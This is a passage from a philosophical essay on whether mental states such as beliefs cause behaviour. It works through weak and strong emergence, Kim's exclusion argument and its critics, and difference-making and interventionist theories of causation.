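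In the same paper, Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett holds that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. On his view, even Ella's suicide would not prove Brown's interpretation better, because Jones could treat his failed prediction as one of the occasional errors that both interpreters expect to make. If every real pattern were also a cause, whether an intention caused Ella's death would depend on which interpreter we asked. Few people will accept that causes depend on the interpreter in this way, even if they accept that patterns do.

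### Weak emergence

Philosophers call a higher-level phenomenon emergent if it depends on lower-level phenomena and yet has some independence from them. Wilson (2024) argues in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* that only two kinds of emergence, weak and strong, can accommodate the usual examples. Of these, only weak emergence is compatible with the view that everything is physical.

The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced an influential version of weak emergence, which he calls "innocent", in *Weak Emergence* (1997) and developed it in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. A property of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from complete information about the system's parts, but only by simulating their interactions one step at a time.

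His example is the R pentomino, a group of five living cells in the Game of Life shaped roughly like the letter R. It grows outwards, throwing off gliders and debris. No formula can be used to work out whether it will grow forever, so one has to run it. It stops growing after 1,103 ticks, leaving a collection of still and blinking shapes in a region of 51 by 109 cells. If the rule were instead that every cell is alive at the next tick, whatever its neighbours are doing, we could predict what would happen to any starting configuration without running it.

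Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with human limits. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same 1,103 steps. *Setting the Demons Loose* disputes the connection between simulation and emergence, arguing that a computation can lack shortcuts without being unpredictable or emergent.

Weak emergence might seem opposed to Dennett's idea of a pattern, because his patterns offer shortcuts and Bedau's definition requires that there be none. The path of a lone glider is a good example of Dennett's idea, but it barely counts as weakly emergent, because following the glider for four ticks is enough to predict its path for ever. Berenstain combines the two ideas in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*. On her account, a system's large-scale states are weakly emergent if they cannot be derived without simulation and also have a compressed description of their own.

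For questions about causes, one of Bedau's own distinctions is more useful than either definition. It separates patterns that can be explained only by the history of their parts from patterns that also have a higher-level explanation. If an irregular mess of cells happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders, the only explanation is the history of each cell. Six identical gliders could also come from a glider gun, a configuration that fires one every 46 ticks, and then the gun explains them too. If something had destroyed the first six, the gun would have produced six more like them, and a gun built from a different arrangement of cells would have done equally well. Bedau's everyday example is a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that everybody in an office arrives late. Particular cars blocked particular commuters, but other cars would have blocked them just as effectively,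 because traffic density had passed a critical level.

Hofstadter made the same point about the air molecules that carried his Chopin étude. Bedau adds the contrasting case of the accidental stream of gliders, a large-scale event with no large-scale explanation. Ana's belief would not explain her refusal if the refusal were like that stream. But if her belief is like the glider gun, she would have refused even if many details of her brain had been different.

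Weak emergence requires no new physics. Every cell in a glider gun follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, and someone who applied those rules to each cell would predict every later state correctly.

### Strong emergence

Conway's Game of Life would show strong emergence if we added a rule that a dead cell with only two living neighbours comes alive when it is part of a chess-playing configuration that is about to lose its queen. Anyone using only the original rules would then mispredict some cells, but only inside chess-playing configurations. The higher level would have powers that the lower-level rules did not give it.

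Some philosophers in Britain once believed that nature is like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, John Stuart Mill thought that organized things follow laws that supplement the more general laws of physics without replacing them. Samuel Alexander called life a "new quality" that arises from physical and chemical processes and brings special laws of behaviour with it. He thought that investigators should accept this with "natural piety" because it has no explanation.

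C. D. Broad gave the most developed version in the 1920s. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who knows everything about the structure of atoms. Broad said the archangel could work out the structure of ammonia but not how ammonia smells to a person. To know the smell, the archangel would need a further law connecting structures of that kind with smells of that kind, which could not be deduced from the laws that govern the atoms.

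In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers defines strong emergence similarly. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from lower-level truths. It is weakly emergent if truths about it are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. Strong emergence would require new fundamental laws, but those laws might only specify which experiences accompany which physical states, as Broad's law about smells does. Physics would then correctly describe how particles move without being a complete account of the world, and the emergent experiences might have no effects.

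If a strongly emergent property moved muscles, particles in a brain would sometimes behave differently from what the laws of physics predict for particles in that arrangement, and causal closure would be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, emergentists generally reject closure, some on scientific grounds and others because of how it feels to act. Conservation of energy does not refute them, since a mind could, as Broad suggested, redistribute the energy in a brain without changing the total. The greater difficulty is the lack of evidence. Strong emergence is logically possible, but Bedau finds no sign of it in contemporary science, and he complains that its defenders nearly always return to one old example, the work of Roger Sperry.

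### What Sperry needs

Hofstadter borrowed his question about the inside of the skull from Sperry, who gave his own answer in 1965. Sperry held that an idea has a causal potency just as real as that of a cell or a nerve impulse. In Nenu's account, he believed that higher-order commands in the brain cause many of the firings of neurons.

"Orders" could mean either kind of emergence. Suppose a physiologist knew the state of every neuron in Ana's brain and the laws by which neurons respond to their inputs. If Ana's idea of herself could make a neuron fire when those laws and inputs implied it wouldn't, Sperry would need strong emergence. If the physiologist's predictions would always be right, weak emergence would be enough.

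Sperry's favourite comparison, a wheel rolling downhill, favours the weaker reading. The wheel as a whole carries each of its atoms along, whatever an atom might have done by itself, which is a good reason to mention the wheel when explaining where an atom went. But every atom still follows the ordinary laws of mechanics, under forces from its neighbours, gravity and the ground. If ideas relate to neurons as the wheel relates to its atoms, they can be as potent as Sperry claimed without any new law. Those who cite him in support of strong emergence need a different example, one in which predictions from the ordinary laws are wrong.

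### Can a whole change its own parts?

Downward causation occurs when a higher-level state causes a lower-level change, as when Ana's belief causes a muscle fibre to contract. Kim argued in 1999 that there is something paradoxical in the idea. Higher-level properties arise from lower-level conditions and would not exist without them, so it is hard to see how they could change those same conditions.

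The problem is most acute if cause and effect are simultaneous. Suppose Ana's belief at noon consists in a certain pattern of neural firing at noon. To cause that pattern, the belief would already have to exist, but it could not exist until the pattern did. The belief also could not abolish the pattern at noon, because then there would be no belief at noon to abolish it. The belief could survive the loss of a few neurons, but it would still need some pattern, and the same question arises for whichever one it has.

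Kim is right about this case, but nobody who thinks that beliefs cause actions has to defend it. Bedau's reply is that downward causation takes time. He considers cell 17, a single cell in the path of a glider gun's output. It comes alive when a glider reaches it, stays alive for three more ticks, and is then dead for forty-two until the next glider arrives. The gun causes this rhythm some distance away and at a later time. A gun could even affect its own parts if one of its gliders hit something and sent debris back towards it, but the debris would damage the gun some ticks after it had fired the glider. In the same way, Ana's thinking of herself as a non-smoker today can change the connections between her neurons and so help determine what she thinks of herself next month.

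Bedau also argues that downward causation poses no special problem. A wave that knocks down a sandcastle dislodges its grains of sand, and nobody finds that mysterious. He can fairly say that a glider gun is no more puzzling. But he also claims that the large-scale cause cannot compete with the small-scale causes, and he wavers over why. Sometimes he says it is identical with the small-scale causes taken together, and sometimes that they constitute it. Hofstadter left the same choice open. If they are identical, there is one cause under two descriptions, but otherwise someone still has to explain what the wave does that its water molecules have not already done.

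In *Top-down Causation without Top-down Causes* (2007), the philosophers Carl Craver and William Bechtel argue that causes and effects are always at the same level. Different levels are related by constitution, in which the activities of the parts make up the activity of the whole. What people call top-down causation is, in their view, a combination of causation within a level and constitution between levels. Ana's thought causes her refusal, and both are at the level of the person. Her refusal consists partly in the contraction of certain muscle fibres. Saying that her thought made those fibres contract conflates these two facts. Similarly, the gun causes a stream of gliders, and the flickering of cell 17 is a small part of that stream.

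This removes the appearance that something at one level acts on things at a lower one. It also helps separate intelligible claims from mysterious ones, because a claim that cannot be broken into causation at one level and constitution between levels is suspect. But the analysis assumes that Ana's thought caused her refusal and explains how her muscles then come to be involved, so it doesn't help anyone who doubts that thoughts cause refusals.

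### The kind of emergence a self-model requires

A self-model does not have to be strongly emergent to affect behaviour. A phone that dims its screen when it estimates that its battery is low shows this, provided we are willing to call the estimate a cause. Engineers designed all its circuits to work by known physical laws, and nobody supposes that the estimate overrides them. If Ana's self-model overrode the laws that govern her neurons, it would certainly be a cause, but physiologists would then have found only part of what makes neurons fire. We do not need to assume that their account is incomplete to say that she refused because of how she thinks of herself.

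The claim requires nothing stronger than weak emergence, and it doesn't require Bedau's strict condition that the behavior be predictable only by simulation. The phone dims its screen at a fixed threshold, so we can predict what it will do without simulating its transistors, and its estimate is no less effective for that. Ana's brain is far more complicated, and perhaps no shortcut would reveal everything she will do, but that would be a fact about how hard she is to predict. For her self-model to be a candidate cause, its effect must be one that would have been the same across many different arrangements of the parts. This is also what separates the glider gun from the accidental stream of gliders. The self-model can meet this condition while every neuron obeys the laws of physics. That also leaves it open to Kim's exclusion argument, because on any particular occasion one of those arrangements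 was present and was already enough to move her head.

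## The exclusion argument against higher-level causes

If the firing of Ana's neurons was enough to move her head, her belief about herself seems to have played no part in causing the movement. Kim developed this idea into the exclusion argument and concluded that mental properties either are physical properties or cause nothing. The idea is older than his work. Raatikainen (2018) notes in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* that philosophers usually credit it to Norman Malcolm, who argued in 1968 that a person's reasons cannot cause her actions.

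### Five claims that cannot all be true

The philosopher Karen Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, presents the problem as a set of five claims. Each is plausible, but at least one must be false:

1. Distinctness: mental properties are not identical to physical properties.
2. Closure: every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Efficacy: mental events sometimes cause physical events, and do so because of their mental properties.
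4. No systematic overdetermination: the effects of mental causes are not regularly overdetermined, as a man's death is when two gunmen shoot him through the heart at the same moment.
5. Exclusion: no effect has more than one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined.

Suppose Ana's head moved because she thought of herself as a non-smoker, as efficacy allows. By closure, the movement also had a sufficient physical cause, such as a pattern of firing in her brain. By distinctness, the thought and the firing are two causes, so by exclusion the movement was overdetermined. The same reasoning applies to everything anybody does on purpose, so actions would routinely be overdetermined, which the fourth claim denies.

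Closure alone does not rule out a mental cause. Kim considered the stronger principle that physical events have only physical causes, but declined to use it because it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The argument therefore depends mostly on the exclusion principle, which Kim called "virtually an analytic truth" (quoted in Raatikainen), meaning that it is true more or less by definition.

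Whether he is right depends on what "overdetermined" means. If an effect is overdetermined whenever it has two sufficient causes, exclusion is trivially true, but then actions might be overdetermined. The usual objection is that this would be too great a coincidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two independent processes, one from the brain and one from the soul, would have to produce the same movement every time anyone acted. But a thought and the neural firing that constitutes it are not independent, so it is no coincidence that both are present. If overdetermination instead requires independent causes, like the two gunmen, then actions are clearly not overdetermined. But exclusion then needs an argument, since an effect might have two sufficient causes, one of which depends on the other.

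### From thoughts to other thoughts

Perhaps Ana felt proud a moment after thinking of herself as a non-smoker. Pride is not a bodily movement, so one might hope that the thought could cause it even if it could not move her head. Kim designed a later version of his argument, the supervenience argument, to close off this possibility. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct it from a book he published in 2005. Let M be Ana's thought and M\* her pride, and let P and P\* be the patterns of neural firing on which they supervene. In this diagram, arrows stand for causation and vertical lines for supervenience:

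```
M   (thought)   --?-->   M*  (pride)
|                        |
P   (firing)    ----->   P*  (later firing)
```

In the first stage, Kim asks why Ana felt proud. One answer is that M caused her pride. Another is that P\* was present, which guarantees the pride whatever happened beforehand. Kim reconciles the two answers by concluding that M can cause M\* only by causing P\*. In the second stage, he points out that P is already a sufficient cause of P\*. Since M and P are distinct and P\* is not overdetermined, exclusion implies that M does not cause P\*, and therefore does not cause M\*.

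If Kim is right, one thought follows another without causing it, like the frames of a film. The frame in which a stone leaves a boy's hand does not cause the later frame in which a window breaks.

In *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, Ned Block (2003) sees no conflict between the two answers in the first stage. Ana's pride can have both an earlier cause and a physical basis, and the two explanations are connected because the physical basis of the thought produces the physical basis of the pride. But Block accepts that the thought could cause the pride only by causing P\*, so he has to resist Kim's argument at the second stage.

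Marras and Yli-Vakkuri find a gap in Kim's argument. The distinctness premise is about properties, but causes are events. Ana's thought and the firing of her neurons might be one event with two properties, which would leave no second cause to exclude. To fill the gap, Kim needs his own theory of events, in which an event is an object having a property at a time. Under that theory, different properties make different events.

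This theory fits badly with exclusion. Murdering and killing are different properties, so Brutus's murder of Caesar and his killing of Caesar would be two events with many of the same effects. These events cannot overdetermine their effects as two gunmen's shots can, because Brutus could not have murdered Caesar without killing him. Kim could reply that only certain properties distinguish events, but then he would have to show that mental properties are among them.

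Even if the thought and the firing are one event, we can still ask which of its properties mattered to what it caused. Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, and his critics asked whether such an event ever moves a body because it is mental. The third of the five claims requires that it sometimes does.

### Denying that mental properties are distinct

Kim's own solution gives up distinctness. He splits pain into a separate kind for each species and identifies each kind with a physical property. He regarded this as second best, because it saves mental causes only by giving up their independence from the physical.

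David Robb (2013), in *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, gives up distinctness without splitting pain into many kinds. He distinguishes types from tropes, both of which philosophers call properties. Many things can share a type, as all red things share redness, but a trope belongs to one thing only, as the redness of a particular blanket does. On his view, types are classes of tropes that resemble one another, and tropes, rather than types, have effects. He quotes Keith Campbell's example of a stove. The stove's temperature today burns you, not temperature in general or the temperature it had yesterday.

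Multiple realizability shows that thinking of oneself as a non-smoker and having a certain pattern of firing are different types, because someone with a slightly different brain could have the thought without that pattern. But according to Robb, there is only one trope in Ana, and it belongs to both types, just as the blanket's colour is a case of both red and scarlet.

Critics reply that the trope might move Ana's head only because it is physical, not because it is mental. Robb thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a trope has an effect because it is physical or because it is mental. A headache has several features, so we can ask which one sent someone to the medicine cabinet. But a trope, such as the headache's painfulness, has no features of its own because it is itself a feature.

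A harder objection to answer is that Ana would still have had her belief if one neuron had behaved differently, but the neural trope would have been a different one, so there seem to be two tropes after all. Robb replies that the belief trope would also have been a different one, though of the same type. This is consistent, but Ana's colleague explains her refusal by how she thinks of herself, and many slightly different versions of her would have thought of themselves that way too. Robb identifies a mental cause but does not explain why its belonging to that mental type matters to what it causes.

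### Sharing the powers of the realizer

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson keep the two properties distinct but deny that they compete. On their view, the causal powers of a mental property are a subset of the powers of the property that realizes it. The firing in Ana's brain has the power to make her refuse a cigarette and the power to produce a particular trace on an electroencephalogram. Her belief has only the first, since someone could have the same belief and produce a different trace. The belief and the firing therefore share a single power to make Ana refuse, which is exercised only once.

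The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Gus stepping on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both hurt her, but nobody concludes that one of them did nothing or that she was hurt twice. The comparison supports the causal role of beliefs more than it first appears to. The belief's powers correspond to the foot, because they are the part of the firing's powers that mattered to the refusal. The firing's power to produce a trace played no part in the refusal, just as Gus's elbows played no part in hurting Lilian.

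Bennett points out that Kim weakened his causal inheritance principle in 1998, so that it requires only that a higher-level property's powers be a subset of its realizer's, and that physicalists need not accept anything stronger. Kim and his opponents therefore agree about much of this, but disagree about whether a belief counts as a cause when the neural firing that realizes it already has the same power. In a comment on *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*, a blog post that defends Shoemaker and Wilson's approach, Eric Thomson suggests that even if the mental powers are a subset of the physical ones, one mental state may lead to another only because of what happens at the lower level.

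### Testing for overdetermination

Bennett keeps the thought and the firing distinct and argues that exclusion is false. In her view, two causes overdetermine an effect only if both of the following are true:

- If the first cause had occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred.
- If the second cause had occurred without the first, the effect would still have occurred.

Neither counts if it is true only in the empty sense that the situation it describes is impossible. Here is how the test works in four cases:

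| First and second cause | Effect with only the first? | Effect with only the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen each shoot a man through the heart | Yes | Yes |
| Two people push a car that neither could move alone | No | No |
| A gunman shoots a man while a bystander shouts | Yes | No |
| Ana's belief, and the firing that realizes it | Probably | No, or the situation is impossible |

If Ana had held her belief without that particular firing, a slightly different pattern would probably have realized it, and she would still have refused. Kim objected that if a mental cause could act without its physical partner, a physical event would have no physical cause, which would violate closure. Block answers with the story of Cain strangling Abel. If the brothers had spent ten years eating food made of different molecules of the same kinds, different molecules would have taken part in the strangling,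 but Abel would still have died. Another physical cause would have replaced the actual one, so closure would still hold.

The other case is the firing without the belief. If "the firing" means only the activity of certain cells, those cells could fire in the same way in a laboratory dish. The firing would then occur without the belief, but it would not make anyone's head shake. If "the firing" also includes the rest of Ana's brain and whatever else makes it amount to a belief, physicalists will deny that it could occur without the belief, because they hold that the physical facts necessitate all the others. Either way, one of the two conditions for overdetermination fails. Bennett concludes that an action can have a mental and a physical sufficient cause without being overdetermined.

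Martin Jones found an apparent counterexample to Bennett's test. Billy does not want to be the only person who shoots the victim, so he waits a split second to see whether Suzy has fired. If she has, he fires at the victim, and both bullets arrive together. If she has not, he fires into the air. The death looks overdetermined, but if Billy had fired and Suzy had not, the victim would have lived. Bennett replies that the relevant event is Billy's firing at the victim, and that if this had occurred without Suzy's shot, the victim would have died.

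This reply is compatible with what she says about Ana, even though the cells in the dish are disconnected from everything else, much like a shot aimed at nothing. Billy's shot can still occur without Suzy's once we specify where he is aiming, but a physicalist will say that once we specify how Ana's neurons connect to everything else, the firing cannot occur without the belief.

The weak point in Bennett's argument is the assumption that the surroundings that turn the firing into a mental state are the same ones that let it have its usual effects. That is plausible for a pain. But if what Ana believes depends partly on her history, her molecule-for-molecule copy could lack the belief and still shake its head. Both conditions would then be true of her belief and her brain state. The conditions are necessary for overdetermination but not sufficient, so it would not follow that Ana's refusal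 was overdetermined. But Bennett would have lost her reason for denying that it was.

Dualists cannot use Bennett's reply. They think that contingent laws connect neural firing to beliefs, so the firing could have occurred in its proper place in Ana's brain without any belief. If closure is true, Ana's head would still have moved. Bennett therefore thinks that the exclusion argument works against dualists who accept closure. List and Stoljar, in *Does the exclusion argument put any pressure on dualism?*, disagree. They point out that properties can be distinct in more than one sense. Being red is not the same property as being coloured, but nothing can be red without being coloured, and it would be odd to treat the two as competing causes. A dualist can say something similar about a thought and its neural basis if the laws of nature never allow the basis to occur without the thought.

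Other critics object to Kim's conception of causation. Kim relied on laws in his early papers, but Raatikainen shows that he later came to favour causation as production, in which energy or momentum passes from cause to effect, and to think that human agency required it. Raatikainen argues that the premises of the exclusion argument do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. List and Menzies, and also Woodward, reject the exclusion principle because they think of causes as difference-makers.

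Bennett doubts that changing the theory of causation is enough. Any acceptable theory has to allow that two gunmen can overdetermine a death, and only the relation between the causes can distinguish their case from Ana's. Bennett also suspects that treating causation as production would not create a problem, since a thought and its neural basis might together transfer a single quantity of energy.

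### Would causal power drain away?

Kim's argument also applies to things other than minds. Ana's neural firing supervenes on the chemistry of her brain, the chemistry on the physics of atoms, and the physics of atoms on that of elementary particles. If the firing excludes the thought, the chemistry ought to exclude the firing, and so on down to the particles. Neurons, viruses and volcanoes would then cause nothing.

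Block adds that physics may have no lowest level. The physicist Hans Dehmelt suggested that particles might have smaller constituents without end. If so, the exclusion principle would imply that every level loses its causal powers to the one below, and nothing causes anything. Block imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer ever kills people, because physicists have not settled whether there is a lowest level. Everyone would reject this defence, and he thinks we should reject the exclusion principle too.

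Kim had replied to an earlier version of the objection in 1998. He pointed out that Socrates's goodness supervenes on his honesty, courage and wisdom, which are all properties of Socrates. Supervenience therefore does not lead from an object to its parts, and the argument cannot transfer Socrates's powers to his atoms. Block answers that power could still drain from Socrates's mental properties to his chemical ones, and from there to his microphysical ones. These are all properties of Socrates too.

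Kim's main defence relies on micro-based properties. Having such a property means consisting of certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. The usual example is being water, if that is the same as being made of H₂O. A micro-based property can give a whole object powers that none of its parts has, as a bowling ball can knock over a pin that no single atom could. The property is identical to the arrangement of parts, so it cannot lose its powers to that arrangement, and causal power stops draining to lower levels wherever there is such an identity.

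Block doubts that there are enough identities to stop it. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although the atoms form a regular crystal in diamond and a disordered mass in glass. Rigid bodies obey the same laws of motion whatever their structure, which suggests that rigidity is a single property with effects of its own. Kim would usually split it into rigidity-in-diamond and rigidity-in-glass. Block asks why anyone should split it when the same laws cover both.

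The same problem applies to Ana's brain. If small differences among ions mean that her belief is not identical to any pattern of firing, they also mean that the firing is not identical to any arrangement of ions, so exclusion threatens the causal power of her neurons as much as that of her belief. If we can ignore those differences when we identify firing with chemistry, we need a reason not to ignore them when we identify the belief with the firing. Without such a reason, exclusion cannot show that neurons cause head movements but beliefs do not.

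The draining objection gives good reason to think the exclusion argument contains a mistake, but it does not explain how a higher-level property has effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers regard this as the real issue. They do not seriously doubt that beliefs and volcanoes cause things, but want to know how that is possible when a lower-level property seems to produce the same effects.

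### The freeloader worry

Even if exclusion is false and Ana's refusal depended on her thought, it might have done so only because the thought depended on the firing, which caused the refusal. The thought would then have no causal power of its own.

For example, a key opens a lock because of the shape of its teeth. Suppose that shape also makes the key look like a mountain range. The resemblance supervenes on the shape, and if the key had not looked like a mountain range, its teeth would have been different and it would probably not have opened the lock. Still, nobody would say that the lock opened because of the resemblance.

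One might test whether Ana's thought helped cause her head to move by keeping the neural firing fixed and removing the thought. If her head would still have moved, the thought appears to have contributed nothing. But Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer noticed that this test can count against the physical property too. If we keep the thought and change the firing, her head still moves, yet few people would conclude that the firing contributed nothing. For a physicalist, it is also impossible to remove the thought while keeping its entire physical basis.

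Bennett concedes that beliefs have no causal powers independent of the physical world, and thinks that every physicalist must accept this whether or not the exclusion argument succeeds. She argues only that we can suppose beliefs have effects without contradicting ourselves, not that they do have effects.

Ana's belief differs from the key's resemblance to a mountain range in that most other patterns of firing that amounted to the same belief would still have made her refuse, whereas most other keys that looked like mountain ranges would not have opened the lock. Whether this difference is enough to make the belief a cause depends on what causation requires.

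## Causes as difference-makers

Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson card. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo asked whether such a pigeon pecks because the card is red or because it is crimson. Kim's exclusion principle supports the second answer, since the card's being crimson is enough to make the pigeon peck and its redness supervenes on its being crimson. Yablo chose red. Saying that the pigeon pecked because the card was crimson suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet card, when in fact it would have pecked at that too.

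Crimson is too specific to be the cause here, and "coloured" would not be specific enough. Proportionality requires a cause to avoid both faults. If this requirement also applies to brains, the exact pattern of firing in Ana's brain may be too specific to be the cause of her refusal, while her belief about herself may be specific enough.

### Two conditions

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn proportionality into a test. A property F makes a difference to a property G if it meets two conditions:

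- Presence condition: if F were present, G would be present.
- Absence condition: if F were absent, G would be absent.

We apply the two conditions to situations relevantly similar to the actual one, such as those with the same pigeon, training and experimental set-up. Red meets both conditions. Crimson fails the absence condition, because a card that was not crimson might have been scarlet, and the pigeon would still have pecked.

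The test also works for quantities. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 mg or more and does nothing at smaller doses. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the presence condition, since 100 mg would not have cured him. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the absence condition, since 200 mg would also have cured him. "At least 150 mg" meets both conditions, so it is the difference-maker.

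David Lewis's standard theory of "if" statements like these makes "if F were present, G would be present" automatically true whenever F and G are both present, so the presence condition would add nothing. The card was coloured and the pigeon did peck, so "coloured" would meet the condition. List and Menzies therefore require the statement to hold in other sufficiently similar situations, including one in which the card is blue. They also forbid reasoning backwards from effects to causes. Otherwise one could argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure must have been high, so there would have been no storm, and the barometer would count as a cause of the storm.

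The key's resemblance to a mountain range fails the presence condition, because most keys with a mountainous outline would not open the lock. Ana's belief meets this condition if she would have refused under every pattern of firing that might then have realized it. Whether the belief meets the absence condition is less certain. If her boss was watching, she might have refused even without thinking of herself as a non-smoker, and the belief would then fail the test even if it actually caused her refusal. List and Menzies set aside cases with a backup cause to keep things simple, so their test is not a complete theory of causation.

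### Monkeys reaching for targets

Their main example comes from Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who wanted to build prosthetic devices that paralysed people could control by intention. They recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

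The recordings measured average firing rates, in spikes per second, and very different sequences of spikes can have the same average. So many different sequences of spikes in individual neurons can realize the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and a particular sequence realizes that intention. According to List and Menzies, the intention makes a difference to the reach but the exact sequence does not, because without it another sequence would probably have realized the same intention and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit.

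A different sequence of spikes would plausibly have led to the same reach, but recordings cannot prove it. Testing it would require changing the spikes rather than observing them. The average firing rate is also a property of neurons, and if a different average would have sent the monkey's arm elsewhere, the average meets both conditions as well as the intention does. The example is therefore evidence against the exact spikes being the cause, but not against the cause being neural.

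### When a mental cause excludes its realizer

List and Menzies also work out when a revised version of Kim's principle is true. On this version, a higher-level property and its realizer cannot both be difference-making causes of the same effect.

Let M be a mental state, N the pattern of firing that realizes it, and B a piece of behaviour. If M makes a difference to B, then N meets the presence condition. N actually occurred and guarantees M, so the closest situations containing N are among the closest containing M, and B occurs in all the closest situations containing M.

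To see whether N meets the absence condition, we have to consider the closest situations without N. In some of them M may be missing too, and B does not occur, because M makes a difference to it. In others M may be present with a different realizer, and the answer depends on what happens there:

- If B still occurs in at least one of them, N fails the absence condition. M is a cause of B and N is not. List and Menzies call the relation between M and B realization-insensitive.
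- If B occurs in none of them, N meets the condition, and both M and N are causes. The relation is then realization-sensitive.

The more specific property can also exclude the more general one. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, it might not have pecked at a red card of another shade, so the cause would be crimson rather than red. If causes are difference-makers, Kim's principle is false as he stated it, and the revised principle holds for some systems but not others.

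If Ana's mind was made up, her belief excludes the exact firing as a cause of her refusal. If she was wavering, so that a slightly different realizer of the same belief would have led her to take the cigarette, her belief may fail the presence condition and not be a cause. For both to be causes, the other realizers must be different enough from the actual one to be ignored when we ask whether the belief guarantees a refusal, yet close enough to matter when we ask what would have happened without the firing. This is a narrow range of cases, and List and Menzies describe such systems as very special.

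They think people usually expect higher-level causes to be realization-insensitive, because people distrust causal claims that hold only by luck. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The disappointed rival moves to a distant city, meets her husband there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. Without the letter, this descendant would never have lived or died. But hardly anyone would say the letter caused the death, because the descendant would not have existed if the rival had left one party a little earlier.

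### Testing the domino computer

We can now test whether Hofstadter's domino stays up because the machine's input stretch contains a prime number of dominoes.

| Dominoes in the input stretch | Prime? | Exactly 641? | Does the domino stay up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | No | No | No |
| 641 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 642 | No | No | No |
| 643 | Yes | No | Yes |

A prime input meets both conditions. An input of exactly 641 fails the absence condition, because the domino also stays up for 643. So the domino stays up because the input is prime, not because it is exactly 641, just as the pigeon pecked because the target was red, not because it was crimson.

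But this result depends on which inputs we compare. If we consider only one domino more or one fewer, the alternatives are 642 and 640. Neither is prime, so the domino falls both times, "exactly 641" now meets the absence condition, and both properties are causes. List and Menzies accept that context helps determine which situations count as similar, and that the rules for this differ between sciences. The machine's response to each input is a fact about the machine, but whether primality excludes the exact number as a cause depends partly on the comparison someone has in mind.

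### What is left for the neurons?

If the firing in Ana's brain did not cause her head to move, it is hard to say what physical event did. Bermúdez and Cahen (2015), in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, argue that List and Menzies's approach therefore saves mental causes by violating causal closure. They consider and reject three replies Menzies could make. He could accept that closure is false, weaken it to require only a physical event sufficient for the effect, or claim that mental causes are usually realization-sensitive after all. Menzies did accept that a physical effect need not have a physical difference-making cause.

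Weakening closure is a better reply than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. The weakened principle would require only that every physical event have a sufficient physical event before it, which is consistent with List and Menzies's argument. But List and Menzies insist that being sufficient for an effect is not the same as causing it, so the weakened principle would no longer be about causes.

Another reply draws on the monkey example. An intention excludes the exact sequence of spikes as a cause of the reach, but it does not exclude the average firing rate if the monkey lacks the intention in all the closest situations where that rate is absent. The reach then has a physical difference-making cause as well as a mental one. This reply works for Ana only if her brain contains a comparable quantity that goes with thinking of herself as a non-smoker. Nobody has found one, and if the realizers of her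 belief have nothing physical in common, the reply fails.

### Woodward's interventions and Baumgartner's objection

The philosopher James Woodward's theory, interventionism, defines causes by what would happen if something changed them. An intervention on X is a change to X that overrides its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is not correlated with any other cause of Y that works by a separate route. Pushing a barometer's needle down by hand is an intervention on the needle, but waiting for the air pressure to fall is not. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed everything not on the route between them.

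This definition seems to suit beliefs, since people change one another's beliefs all the time and watch what follows. But Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, shows that Woodward's original version, published in 2003, rules them out as causes of movement. Applied to Ana, his argument goes like this:

1. If Ana's belief causes her head to move, someone could in principle change the belief without also changing any cause of the movement that works by a separate route.
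2. The firing of her neurons is such a cause. It does not work by way of the belief, because it realizes the belief and does not cause it.
3. So someone could in principle change the belief without changing the firing.
4. But the belief supervenes on the firing, so this is impossible.
5. So the belief does not cause her head to move.

The argument does not need Kim's premise about overdetermination. Baumgartner does not accept its conclusion. He thinks science should determine whether beliefs move bodies, and that a definition of causation that settles the matter in advance may be flawed.

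We can't show that the belief causes the movement by leaving the neurons out of the model and considering only the belief and the movement. If we could ignore a relevant cause in this way, we could also leave out air pressure and conclude that barometers cause storms.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already suggested a better solution in 2007. A test of whether a belief causes a movement should hold fixed the common causes of the two, but not the belief's physical basis. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, likewise traces exclusion arguments to mistakes about what to hold fixed. He amended his theory so that an intervention on a belief may also change whatever realizes it. An experimenter who changes Ana's belief changes her neurons in the same act, and Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, argues that this does not confound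 the experiment.

Woodward supports the amendment with an example about cholesterol. A person's total cholesterol is the sum of a low-density kind, which promotes heart disease, and a high-density kind, which prevents it. Nobody studying the effects of the total would try to change it while holding both kinds fixed, because that is impossible.

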